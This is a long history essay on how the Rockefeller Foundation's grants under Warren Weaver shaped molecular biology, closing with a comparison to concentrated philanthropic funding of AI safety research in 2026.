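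Yoxen's account is more convincing for the 1950s than for the 1930s. Weaver did steer Linus Pauling towards haemoglobin, but in 1936 he admitted that much of his money had merely added to the quantity of existing research. The eight grants that the Foundation labelled "molecular biology" in 1938 had too little in common to form a coordinated effort to solve a few problems.

John Fuerst put more emphasis on ideas, arguing that physics had given biology research questions as well as tools, because physicists expected to explain living things by reducing them to their molecules. On this view, the belief that a protein's weight was worth knowing mattered more than the ultracentrifuge used to measure it.

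Abir-Am replied that Yoxen and Fuerst had taken the Foundation's philosophy too seriously. She described it as a slightly old-fashioned positivism and denied that the officers had turned it directly into a policy for choosing grants. In her view, the movement of techniques was what counted in practice. The Foundation's publications suggest that she was right about the officers, since both Fosdick and Weaver doubted that scientists could explain an organism by studying its parts one at a time. But a grant can encourage reductionism even if the person who awards it is not a reductionist, because a biochemist with a new ultracentrifuge will probably look for questions it can help answer.

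Ditta Bartels asked in the title of her reply whether the Foundation's policy was a "success or failure". The answer depends on what Weaver was trying to do. Kohler stresses that he wanted to apply physical techniques across biology and did not aim to develop disciplines as such. By that standard, the isotope experiments at Columbia were a success. The lack of any department of molecular biology in 1950 would count as a failure only if Weaver had meant to found a discipline.

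Robert Olby's reply, *The Sheriff and the Cowboys*, discussed Weaver's support of William Astbury and Pauling. These two cases fit poorly with Abir-Am's thesis of technology transfer, because both men were already experts in X-ray diffraction and the Foundation's money mainly changed what they studied with it. Abir-Am could reasonably answer that the technique moved into biology with them. But then "technology transfer" includes changing what scientists chose to study, and her position is closer to Yoxen's than it first appears.

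In her reply to the four, Abir-Am defended the ideas of technology transfer and colonisation together, but rejected the idea that molecular biology grew out of a reductionist theory. She also accused her opponents of a kind of sociological determinism, in which the existence of a funding policy is enough to explain a discipline that appeared decades later. She was equally suspicious of histories in which ideas spread without help from money or institutions.

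### Disagreements of fact and of definition

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could settle them. A historian could test whether the Foundation changed scientists' research questions by comparing their work before and after they applied for funding. Pauling's letters allow this comparison, and they show a change. A historian would need a list of all the applications that the officers discouraged or refused to find out whether Needham's treatment was typical.

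The claim that Weaver favoured established managers of research is partly true. Five scientists led the early project grants that Kohler considers typical. Three of them, The Svedberg, Niels Bohr and August Krogh, had already won Nobel Prizes, and a fourth, Harold Urey, won his in 1934, the year of his grant. But George Beadle, Delbrück and Perutz were young and had no laboratories of their own when they first received help. Such people could get fellowships and salaries more easily than project grants.

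Much of the rest depends on what "molecular biology" means:

| Meaning of "molecular biology" | Example | The Foundation's part |
|---|---|---|
| The use of physical and chemical techniques on living matter, as in Weaver's definition of 1938 | Tracing heavy nitrogen through a rat | Large: it paid for many of the machines, projects and fellowships |
| The explanation of life, including heredity, by the structure of large molecules | The protein helix and the double helix | Substantial but shared with other funders |
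| A discipline with its own institutes, posts and journal | The European institutes founded from about 1960 | Mostly indirect, through people it had supported earlier |

Kohler wrote mainly about the first of these and Abir-Am about the third, so they can both be right. A history that starts in the 1930s will give the Foundation a larger role than one that starts with the double helix. Rheinberger counts the two decades from 1930 as the first phase of molecular biology. He says the field gained scientific visibility in the 25 years after the war, when people who wanted to belong to it increasingly used its name.

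Even if "molecular biology" means the discipline of the 1960s, Abir-Am and her critics still disagree about how much later it would have emerged, or how much smaller it would have been, without the earlier grants.

### Kay's social-control thesis

Kay was less concerned with who deserved the credit. In her 1993 book, and again in the essay *Biopower* (Kay, 2001), she argued that Weaver's programme aimed to develop the life sciences, including psychology, for social control. She took the word "biopower" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the ways modern institutions manage the health, reproduction and habits of whole populations.

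Kay's argument begins with the fears of the Foundation's leaders. In 1928, the year of the reorganisation, Fosdick published *The Old Savage and the New Civilization*, which expressed a common worry that people were not fit to manage the power science had given them. The Foundation therefore wanted a science of human behaviour. Weaver believed that controlling something required predicting it, and that prediction was most powerful at the level of atoms and molecules. She argues that this led him to fund genetics and biochemistry, which had been largely separate, and to push both towards the study of molecules. An experiment on an enzyme could therefore serve a social programme even with no obvious connection to society.

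The archives support her account of how the officers talked. Weaver's statement of February 1934 is the most striking example, but in a paper of January 1933, which Kohler quotes, he also hoped that science would bring the individual into "a more accurately adjusted and a happier relationship with our modern scientific civilization". He continued to talk this way after the Depression. In March 1950, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he was still asking why science seemed to know "so much more about atoms than we do about men".

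Kohler and Kay read many of the same files and drew different conclusions. Kohler saw Weaver as defending science when some people wanted a moratorium on research, and as having to persuade trustees who cared about social problems. Kay took Weaver's language as a statement of the programme's purpose. Weaver could have meant what he said and also known that it would please the trustees, so quotations alone will not show which historian is right.

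The pattern of spending is a better test, and it counts against Kay's thesis. By the end of 1937, the division had dropped psychology, sex research and the study of hormones, the parts of the original plan closest to social control, while its support for biochemistry and organic chemistry grew. Weaver also gave little support to mammalian genetics, although it was more relevant to human heredity than research on bread mould was. Kay could answer that control through molecules was always a long-term project, but then almost any grant for basic research would fit her thesis. The thesis fits the Foundation as a whole better than it fits Weaver's division, because Alan Gregg's division continued to fund psychiatry.

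It is also doubtful that the scientists had the same purpose. *Lily E Kay & Rockefeller Foundation* (2023), a blog repost of a description of Kay's book, attributes "a shared vision of science and society" to "key scientists and their sponsors". At Caltech, her main example, scientists differed in their views and aims. Robert Millikan, who ran the institute, joined the board of the Human Betterment Foundation, a Pasadena organisation that promoted compulsory sterilisation. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who ran the biology division, had resigned from a eugenics committee in 1915 and later criticised the movement in print. Delbrück came to biology hoping to discover something new about physics.

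Pauling is the best example for Kay's argument about social control. In 1968 he suggested tattooing a mark on the foreheads of people who carried the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, so that two carriers would recognise each other and not have children together. This was a form of social control based directly on research from his laboratory. But he proposed it more than thirty years after Weaver's first grant for haemoglobin, and his letters of 1934 discuss the protein's structure and how it takes up oxygen.

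Bernal, a member of Needham's circle, wanted society to plan science and argued for this more openly than Weaver did, yet the Foundation refused the group an institute. Weaver's officers do not seem to have chosen scientists for their belief in social planning. Most grantees probably shared the general hope that biology would improve human life, but there is little evidence that they designed their experiments with social control in mind.

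Kay's claim that the Foundation shaped the kind of biology scientists did is stronger, and it does not depend on the Foundation's motive. Weaver thought that proteins took part in almost every vital process, and Caltech's plans reflected this. In December 1945 Pauling and Beadle sent him a research programme on what they considered the central problems of biology, which gave proteins a leading role. They put the cost at $6 million over 15 years, or $400,000 a year. The Foundation eventually gave a quarter of the annual sum, $100,000, for seven years, which was still enough to hold chemists and biologists to a common plan. Its influence was probably weaker elsewhere, since nearly half of its money for biology went to basic support not tied to one discipline.

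Even in Kay's history, the Foundation matters less by the 1950s. She traces how biologists came to think of the gene as nucleic acid instead of protein, and as a carrier of information. In *Biopower* she connects the second change with code-breaking methods from the Second World War, and follows it to Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei's work on the genetic code in 1961. Weaver's programme had helped bring genetics and biochemistry together, but it was not the source of the idea that genes contain a code.

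### García Deister and the operon

García Deister agrees with Abir-Am about the Foundation but thinks she did not go far enough. García Deister presents the standard view as three claims: that the Foundation was instrumental in the development of molecular biology, that it achieved this by paying for research on the fundamental problems of life, and that gene regulation was one of those problems. Abir-Am had attacked only the first. García Deister uses the operon, the first mechanism of gene regulation that biologists worked out, to question the other two.

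The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes enzymes for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is available. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained this in 1961. One gene produces a repressor, which attaches to a site called the operator when there is no lactose. This blocks the neighbouring genes, so the cell makes almost none of the enzymes. When lactose arrives, it disables the repressor and the genes become active. An operon is a group of genes controlled by one operator.

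In 1961, Jacob and Monod were not sure whether the repressor attached to the DNA itself or to the copy of the genetic message in the cell, and their model had a version for each. They had no conclusive evidence for either, but by 1963 they had settled on the DNA.

García Deister argues that the problem the operon solved did not exist in that form until the work was well under way, although many histories present it as one of biology's great problems. In the 1950s Jacob was studying how a virus can lie dormant inside a bacterium, while Monod was studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when they need it. They used different organisms and, from 1954, worked on different floors. They talked in the corridors, and by 1958 Jacob was lecturing on the similarity between their results. They did not have a single question, about how a cell switches its genes on and off, until then.

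Nobody could have put this question in a funding plan in advance. Pauling's 1945 list did not include it. Even in 1961, participants at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting on regulation discussed the control of genes together with the control of enzymes a cell had already made, and they often found the two hard to separate.

The work in Paris depended on people and techniques that moved between laboratories. Researchers travelled between France and the United States, and Jacob relied on experimental systems that Delbrück's group in California had helped to develop. The Foundation contributed apparatus in the mid-1950s, when Monod became head of a new department. French biologists especially valued American foundation money because they wanted to separate their research from medicine, a goal that French institutions did not prioritise. García Deister concludes that the Foundation's real policy was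 to move techniques from physics into biology, and that the policy was never organised around predefined biological problems.

This is a good argument against Yoxen, who treated gene regulation as one of the problems the new establishment had organised its research around. It is weaker against Kohler, who had concluded by 1991 that Weaver backed people with a certain style of work and was not trying to solve a list of problems.

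The operon is also only one case, and García Deister may exaggerate how new the question was. Monod had been studying how bacteria adapt to different sugars since the early 1940s, so he had half the problem long before he joined it to Jacob's. Other parts of molecular biology did begin with a well-defined problem, such as Pauling's long search for how a protein chain folds, which the Foundation helped pay for.

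## Comparing places, discoveries and funders to estimate the effect

The Foundation did not award its grants at random, so any estimate of their effect has to rely on comparisons. Researchers can ask who paid for a particular discovery, whether countries that received more Rockefeller money built institutes sooner, and what economists have since learned from similar grants.

### Who paid for the double helix

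James Watson and Francis Crick built their model of DNA in Cambridge early in 1953, mostly from other people's evidence. X-ray photographs from King's College London pointed to a helix that made a full turn every 3.4 nanometres. Its flat bases lay 0.34 nanometres apart, so each chain had ten per turn. The symmetry of the crystals implied two chains running in opposite directions. Watson then found that adenine could pair with thymine, and guanine with cytosine. Both pairs had the same width, so the helix could keep a constant diameter whatever the order of the bases. As Physics Today's *Rosalind Franklin and the double helix* explains, the pairing also accounted for Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains about equal amounts of the two bases in each pair. If adenine makes up 30 per cent of human DNA, thymine must make up another 30, leaving 20 per cent each for guanine and cytosine.

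None of the four scientists most closely involved in discovering DNA's structure depended on the Foundation for a living. In their paper, Watson and Crick thanked only one funder, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which had given Watson a fellowship. Britain's Medical Research Council supported Crick in Cambridge and employed Maurice Wilkins at King's. Rosalind Franklin arrived at King's in January 1951 on a fellowship from Turner and Newall, an asbestos manufacturer (King's College London's *Rosalind Franklin (1920-1958)*). The fellowship paid her through 1953, while she finished her work on DNA and moved to Birkbeck College to study viruses.

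The Foundation came closest to the discovery of DNA's structure through its grants to King's College London. According to the college's *The Biophysics unit at King's*, the physicist John Randall's group began in 1946 in collaboration with the Royal Society, and the Medical Research Council and the Foundation joined a year later. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1947* lists $21,000 for the group, or 2.4 per cent of the year's grants in experimental biology. About a third was for junior salaries and the rest for research and equipment. The Foundation expected Randall's 15 scientists to study cell division, chromosomes, gels and blood cells, and did not mention DNA. The college's *Annual Report* (1951) records a further £13,000 over four years, or about $36,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

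Wilkins and the student Raymond Gosling obtained good pictures of DNA with X-ray equipment that Randall and Gosling had set up to examine ram sperm (King's College London's *Maurice Wilkins (1916-2004)*). Rockefeller money may have helped buy this equipment. It is not clear who paid for the small Philips camera that Franklin and Gosling used for Photo 51, the famous image of May 1952. Because the unit belonged to the Medical Research Council, Wilkins would probably have photographed DNA without the Foundation, though perhaps with less equipment and fewer junior colleagues.

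In 1947 the Foundation also gave William Astbury at Leeds $85,000 to last at least ten years, four times as much as King's received. Astbury had published the first X-ray photographs of DNA in 1938 and had more experience with biological fibres than anyone at King's. In 1951 his assistant Elwyn Beighton took photographs with the same cross-shaped pattern as Photo 51, about a year before Franklin and Gosling, but Astbury did not pursue them. Leeds already had the necessary picture, so a shortage of Rockefeller money was not what held it back.

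Several other people supplied essential pieces. The chemist Rudolf Signer, in Bern, gave Wilkins unusually long and undamaged DNA. Signer had measured DNA's size in the 1930s with Einar Hammarsten of Stockholm, whose institute the Foundation also funded. In Cambridge, the crystallographer Jerry Donohue told Watson that the textbooks showed the bases in the wrong chemical form, which had kept the pairs from fitting. Donohue had trained at Caltech and was visiting on a fellowship from the Guggenheim Foundation, another American charity. Crick learned of the crystal symmetry from a report on King's, which Randall's group had prepared for the Medical Research Council and Max Perutz had passed on. He quickly saw the symmetry's importance because he had been studying haemoglobin crystals that shared it.

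Oswald Avery discovered that DNA could carry a heritable trait while working at the Rockefeller Institute, which is easily confused with the Foundation but was twelve years older and had its own endowment and scientific directors. He had been studying the bacterium involved since 1913, according to Rockefeller University (2000), so neither his subject nor his post depended on Weaver. However, his colleague Maclyn McCarty did part of the work on one of the National Research Council medical fellowships that the Foundation paid for.

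| Contribution | Main payer | Link to the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Avery, MacLeod and McCarty: DNA carries a heritable trait | Rockefeller Institute | Funded the fellowships of which McCarty held one |
| Chargaff: equal amounts of paired bases | Not clear | Had supported other research in his department |
| Wilkins: good early photographs of DNA | Medical Research Council | Gave the unit money for equipment and junior staff |
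| Franklin: two distinct forms of DNA and better photographs | Turner and Newall | Supported the unit where she worked |
| Donohue: correct form of the bases | Guggenheim Foundation | Had supported the laboratory where he trained |
| Watson: base pairing | National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis | Had given his teacher, Salvador Luria, a fellowship |
| Crick: two chains in opposite directions | Medical Research Council | Had kept Perutz's haemoglobin research going |

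The right-hand column is easy to fill, because the Foundation supported so many fellows that one could find some connection to almost any major discovery in the field. The direct funders are more informative. By 1953 a British government agency, an American polio charity and a manufacturer were paying for research on DNA. At most two or three of the seven contributions would have been in doubt without a Rockefeller grant at the time.

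Other scientists were also close to working out the structure of DNA. By mid-March 1953 Franklin had drafted a paper describing a two-chain helix for one form of DNA, though she had not found the base pairs. Someone would probably have completed the structure within a few years.

### What the Foundation did for Cambridge

Perutz's group in Cambridge depended much more heavily on the Foundation. Perutz began studying haemoglobin with X-rays in 1937. After Germany annexed Austria, Lawrence Bragg obtained a Rockefeller grant for him, which started in 1939. Perutz wrote in *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology* that the grant "saved my scientific career".

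Perutz could not work out the structure of haemoglobin from X-ray photographs alone. Each spot on the film comes from a wave that the crystal scatters. The spot's darkness shows the wave's strength, but the film does not record its phase, which is the position of its peaks and troughs relative to those of the other waves. A crystallographer needs both the strength and the phase to calculate where the atoms are. In 1953 Perutz showed that he could recover the phases by attaching a heavy atom, such as mercury, to every haemoglobin molecule without disturbing the crystal.

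The method works because waves add. If P is the strength of the wave from the plain protein, H that from the heavy atom alone and C that from the two combined, then

C² = P² + H² + 2PH cos(φP − φH)

where φP and φH are the phases. The films give P and C. Once the crystallographer has located the heavy atom, H and φH follow by calculation, and only φP is unknown. As an invented example, let P be 100, H 30 and C 120. The cosine is then 0.58, so the protein's phase lies about 54 degrees to one side or the other of the heavy atom's. A second heavy atom, attached somewhere else, shows which of the two is right. Perutz had to do this for every spot, and he did not have a model of haemoglobin until 1959, 22 years after he began.

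The Foundation paid Perutz's salary for only the first part of this. He gave two accounts of who ended the arrangement. In one, the Foundation decided towards the end of the war that the university should take over, and he found himself without a job. In the other, *Dr. M. F. Perutz*, Bragg felt they could no longer impose on the Foundation's generosity and found him a fellowship from the chemical company ICI. By 1947 Perutz and his colleague John Kendrew were both about to run out of money, and the university offered nothing.

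David Keilin, a Cambridge biologist who had lent Perutz and Kendrew laboratory space, suggested asking the Medical Research Council for money. The Foundation had funded Keilin's own research continuously since 1935. Bragg told Edward Mellanby, the council's secretary, that Perutz and Kendrew were on a treasure hunt with only the remotest chance of success. Mellanby agreed to pay, and in October 1947 the council set up a research unit with the two of them as its first members. Crick, Watson and several other future leaders of the field soon joined. The unit grew into the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which opened in 1962 with about thirty scientists on the council's payroll.

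After 1947 the Foundation was a useful second funder. The council paid an engineer to design an X-ray tube ten times as strong as those on the market, and the Foundation bought precision cameras in America. Perutz thought the tube and cameras together made his group the best equipped in the field and made the first protein structures possible. He gave the council most of the credit for patience, because it supported the unit through many years when it had few results.

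If the Foundation had refused Bragg in 1939, Perutz would very likely have had to find other work. Kendrew might then have gone elsewhere in 1945, and the council would have had no haemoglobin project to rescue two years later. Few of Weaver's grants can so plausibly be said to have changed the course of the subject. However, the British authorities interned Perutz in 1940, and he later spent part of the war on military research, so he did much less crystallography during his six years on the salary than the dates suggest. The salary mainly kept him in Cambridge. When he was again at risk of leaving in 1947, a public agency funded his work.

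### The institutes founded around 1960

In *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war Europe* (2002), the historian Bruno Strasser compared the first institutes of molecular biology in Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland. All four countries founded them around 1960. If the Foundation's earlier grants had determined the timing, countries that received more of its money should have founded theirs first.

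Germany had received a great deal of Foundation money. Around 1930 the Foundation agreed to build institutes for cell physiology and physics in Berlin, and Weaver later supported Alfred Kühn's genetics. The Nazis then drove out many of the scientists, and the war isolated most of those who stayed. When the University of Cologne opened an institute of genetics in 1962, its first leader was Max Delbrück, whom the Foundation had helped establish in the United States. By then, the fellowship that had taken him to Caltech mattered more to German molecular biology than the buildings in Berlin did.

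In France, the Foundation had given fellowships to Boris Ephrussi and Jacques Monod, and it helped laboratories recover after the war. Its *Annual Report 1956* lists an Institute of Genetics at the National Center for Scientific Research, apparently the French state agency CNRS. But the field's expansion came from Charles de Gaulle's government, which set up a new body to plan research and made molecular biology one of its first priorities. The historian Jean-Paul Gaudillière describes how French biochemists and molecular biologists formed a network in the 1960s, with the new body's support, to study messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene. He also stresses, in a passage that Rheinberger quotes, that the Pasteur Institute used American resources while keeping its own approach.

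Switzerland is harder to reconcile with the view that earlier grants were decisive. Weaver had funded hormone chemistry in Zurich, but the institute developed in Geneva, from an electron microscopy group around the physicist Jean Weigle. Weigle moved to Caltech and worked with Delbrück on viruses, so here too the Foundation's influence was mostly indirect.

Some of Weaver's main European recipients are also missing from Rheinberger's list of European centres in the new network after the war. The list includes Cambridge, Paris, Geneva and Brussels, but not Uppsala, Stockholm, Leeds or Copenhagen. The embryologist John Runnström's group in Stockholm alone had received about $180,000 since 1932, more than twice what Perutz's laboratory ever received. However, the list is not meant to be complete, and all four omitted places did excellent research.

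Earlier Rockefeller money is therefore a poor predictor of when an institute was founded. Governments across western Europe began to plan for science at about the same time, after the successes of the 1950s, and Rheinberger adds that they worried about an American lead. The grants may predict strength a little better, since Cambridge had the longest continuous tradition of Foundation support among the four national centres and became the strongest of them. But Cambridge was already exceptional in physics when the Foundation arrived, so this evidence is doubtful too. Because the Foundation preferred strong universities, a comparison of only four countries cannot separate the effect of its money from the quality of the recipients.

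### What later studies of grants have found

Modern studies have much larger samples and better controls, and their results are mixed.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications to the National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. They compared scientists whose applications scored just above and just below the line for funding, since these scientists are very similar. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggest the effect was small because scientists who missed out usually found money elsewhere.

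Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found a more encouraging result in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds selected biologists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. They compared 73 of its investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mostly on ordinary government grants. After adjusting for the scientists' previous records, they estimated that the programme increased the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The Hughes investigators also had more papers that flopped, as one would expect if they took greater risks.

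The institute did not choose its investigators at random, so some of the difference may come from talent that the adjustment missed. It also gave them more money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of flexibility. The closest parallel in Weaver's programme is the flexible support he gave only in the early 1950s, while his project grants of the 1930s were closer to the ordinary government grants in the comparison group.

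Concentrating funding looks less promising. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), by Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen, reviewed 92 papers. A substantial share of the statistical research found that as grants grew, results stopped increasing or increased more slowly than the money. Most arguments in the literature favoured spreading money among more people.

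There is also good evidence on training. *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (2021), by Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train at the National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War. Those who attended were twice as likely to take up a research career as similar applicants who passed the first stage of selection but were then turned down. They also kept to a style of research they had learned there. This makes it more plausible that a year in Uppsala or Pasadena could redirect a young scientist for life, as it seems to have done for Elvin Kabat and Delbrück.

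A different approach is to start from discoveries and ask where they happened. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, Hollingsworth (2002) drew on case studies in about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and counted a discovery as major mainly if it had won or nearly won an important prize. The Rockefeller Institute, later Rockefeller University, had more major discoveries than any other organisation, though it was relatively small. Hollingsworth attributes this to its freedom to make its own appointments and change direction, a moderate variety of disciplines, frequent contact between them, and leaders who could bring them together.

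Hollingsworth and his colleagues also studied well-regarded laboratories that had made few major discoveries, which makes their explanation more credible than one based only on successful laboratories. But success attracts good leaders and new money, so some of these qualities may have resulted from the discoveries. The finding also makes it harder to credit Weaver's way of managing science, because Simon Flexner, who criticized him in 1934, had built up the institute by leaving its department heads alone.

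### Why mature fields are a poor guide

Most of these studies measure research in fields that already had plenty of laboratories, equipment and funders. Jacob and Lefgren's 7 per cent is low because an applicant whom one agency turned down could apply to another. A physicist who wanted to move into biology in 1935 had far fewer places to apply, so the same grant could have made a much bigger difference to what he did. In Perutz's first crisis, in 1939, the Rockefeller grant may have been his only realistic chance, but in his second, in 1947, he had an alternative within months.

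Average returns also hide any increasing returns at low levels of funding. A laboratory in the 1930s could not measure a protein's molecular weight by ultracentrifuge until it could afford to buy a machine or send someone to use the one in Uppsala. A study of modern laboratories that already have their essential equipment will find only the diminishing returns to further funding.

The usual measures, papers and citations over five years, are another problem. They would have missed most of Robert Corey's value to Pauling, because his patient work on small crystals did not lead to a major result until 1951. They would also miss new instruments and students who later founded laboratories, both of which a young field needs.

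None of this proves that the returns in molecular biology were high. A young field has more dead ends and fewer experts who can recognise them, as Weaver's enthusiasm for Dorothy Wrinch showed. The modern studies don't establish how large the effect was in the 1930s. A direct test would compare the later careers of scientists Weaver's officers supported with those of similar scientists they visited and turned down. Many of the names might be in the officers' diaries.

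### An estimate in years

The arrival of public money puts a rough limit on how many years the programme could have advanced the field. Weaver's project grants began in earnest in 1934, and by about 1947 the National Institutes of Health and the Medical Research Council were paying for similar research. The programme therefore had a lead of about 13 years, but the war took most scientists away from such work for about five of them, which lowers the limit to about eight years.

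Other patrons, such as the Macy Foundation and the wool industry, would have paid for part of the work done in those eight years. If between a third and two thirds of the field's work had gone ahead without the Foundation, the field would have lost between 2.7 and 5.3 years of research. It might have made up some of this after the war, when commercial centrifuges and cheap isotopes made the work faster, but it might also have lost some of its best people for good. Allowing for both, a reasonable range for the loss is two to six years, with about four most likely.

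The effect was probably uneven:

| Part of the field | Likely advance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Isotopic tracers and methods of separating proteins | 2 to 5 years | Other patrons would have supported some of the same people, more slowly |
| Structures of proteins | 3 to 8 years | Perutz would have left research and Pauling would have come to proteins later |
| Structure of DNA | 0 to 3 years | King's would still have photographed DNA, and a group somewhere would have built a model |
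| European institutes | 0 to 3 years | Governments would have acted at about the same time, with fewer experienced leaders to choose from |

These estimates are judgements, and they depend most on how much of the work would have gone ahead anyway. A figure of one or two years is defensible if other charities would have funded the work had Rockefeller not done so. Someone who thinks Perutz, Delbrück and Pauling were irreplaceable could defend ten years for protein structure, but hardly for DNA, which had so many independent funders.

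The programme may have affected what kind of biology developed more than when it developed. Without it, Pauling might have worked on the chemistry of smaller molecules for longer, and protein crystallography might have developed around Bernal in London or Dorothy Hodgkin in Oxford. Geneticists would still have turned to bacteria and viruses eventually, since Luria and others were interested in them independently, but perhaps without a physicist of Delbrück's influence to organise the work. By 1950 the field would probably have had fewer physicists and chemists and closer ties to medicine, because the public agencies and the polio charity that replaced the Foundation all had medical aims.

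## What the case suggests for a dominant funder of AI safety research

AI safety research tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers work on alignment, or making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Others study what happens inside a model, test whether it could help someone make a weapon, or design safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to evade them. Very few people did this work ten years ago. One philanthropic funder has paid for much of the growth since, so its position resembles Weaver's in some ways.

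### Who pays for it in late 2026

The dominant funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Adjusted for inflation, $1 billion is roughly twenty times Weaver's annual budget in the early 1930s.

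Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that a small grantmaking platform keeps up to date, covers thirteen philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
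| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72% | 54% |

Manifund's $409 million is higher than Coefficient's own figure because it includes the whole of two funds that also cover some other work. Coefficient's 2026 share depends heavily on counting $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, the share would be 62 per cent, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants. Some of the other funders are also less independent than they look. Moskovitz provided $29 million, nearly half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

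Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety is much harder to estimate. AI companies employ their own safety teams but rarely disclose what these cost, and the same work often makes a product more reliable. Manifund mentions only some of the government money, such as an American programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Coefficient's share of the total would be 27 per cent if companies and governments together spent as much as the philanthropies, and about 14 per cent if they spent three times as much.

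Weaver's $2 million a year was only about 6 per cent of the $31 million that American universities and medical schools spent on research in 1940, but an academic who wanted to use physics in biology had few other funders. Coefficient is likewise the dominant source of money for independent safety researchers, while a safety team inside an AI company may be barely affected by it.

### Dependence on one source

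Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of the field's philanthropic money, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had supported such work first. It also reported that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source.

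According to the same article, Coefficient can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. This estimate is not independent, since Coefficient was appealing to donors it hoped to advise. But the reasoning is plausible. A new donor can support groups that Good Ventures avoids, such as some conservative policy organisations, and each new dollar may allow a grantee to accept another dollar from Coefficient.

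If every grantee refused to take more than half its money from Coefficient, Coefficient could give only as much as all other funders combined. On Manifund's figures, that limit would have been $157 million in 2025, when Coefficient gave $409 million. In 2026 the limit would be $852 million, and Coefficient plans to give $1 billion. The rule was impossible to apply across the field in 2025 but is now almost workable, provided the other funders give what they have promised.

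A grantee can have many funders and still depend on one. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced more than $30 million in new commitments from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Longterm Wiki (2026), an unofficial database, lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. If that record is right and the announced total includes the whole grant, most of the money came from Coefficient.

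Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, makes the fullest case against this dependence in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He compares it to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. His test is whether another funder could replace a grantee's main one, and he thinks often none could. A single officer's judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also worries that a scandal or financial loss at one funder could hurt every grantee at once, as happened on a smaller scale when the FTX Foundation collapsed.

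Lewars runs a fund that could benefit from his advice, and he tells readers to discount it for that reason. He also accepts that new funders would compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers and might hire people with the same views. He proposes that other funders grow until they can take the opposite side of a close decision, but he does not want Coefficient to shrink.

In *Turning risk appetite into impact* (2026), Eric Gilliam draws a different lesson. He offers Weaver as a model for the OpenAI Foundation and urges it to back very young fields for decades with almost no diversification. He says Weaver put about 80 per cent of his budget into molecular biology for two decades. That figure is roughly right for biology as a whole before the agricultural programme grew, but Weaver diversified a good deal within biology. Gilliam is also writing mainly about scientific research in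 general, not AI safety, and he wants the new donors to back several people like Weaver at once.

Coefficient has also looked to Rockefeller history, though often to other parts of it. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy’s Success Stories*, an early review of a casebook of a hundred foundation projects, credits the research behind the Green Revolution and does not mention molecular biology. It concludes that a funder's choice of sector probably matters more than its tactics. It also criticizes the casebook for leaving out failures, because readers then can't tell how often similar projects failed. The count of fifteen Nobel laureates out of eighteen also leaves out failures.

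### How the two cases compare

| Feature | Weaver's programme in the 1930s | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of funding | Dominant among patrons of physical methods in academic biology; a small part of all research spending | About half of philanthropic money; an unknown but smaller share of all spending |
| Transferable techniques | Instruments that already worked in physics and chemistry | Tests and software that spread quickly but also become outdated quickly |
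| Tests of success | Other laboratories could check a structure or a molecular weight | Good results on present models may not hold for later ones |
| Cost of entry | A few thousand dollars a year where a university had the equipment | Low for small studies; very high for experiments on the largest models |
| Competing employers | Few, especially in the Depression | AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year |
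| Who could take over | Public agencies, from about 1947 | New donors, governments and the AI companies themselves |

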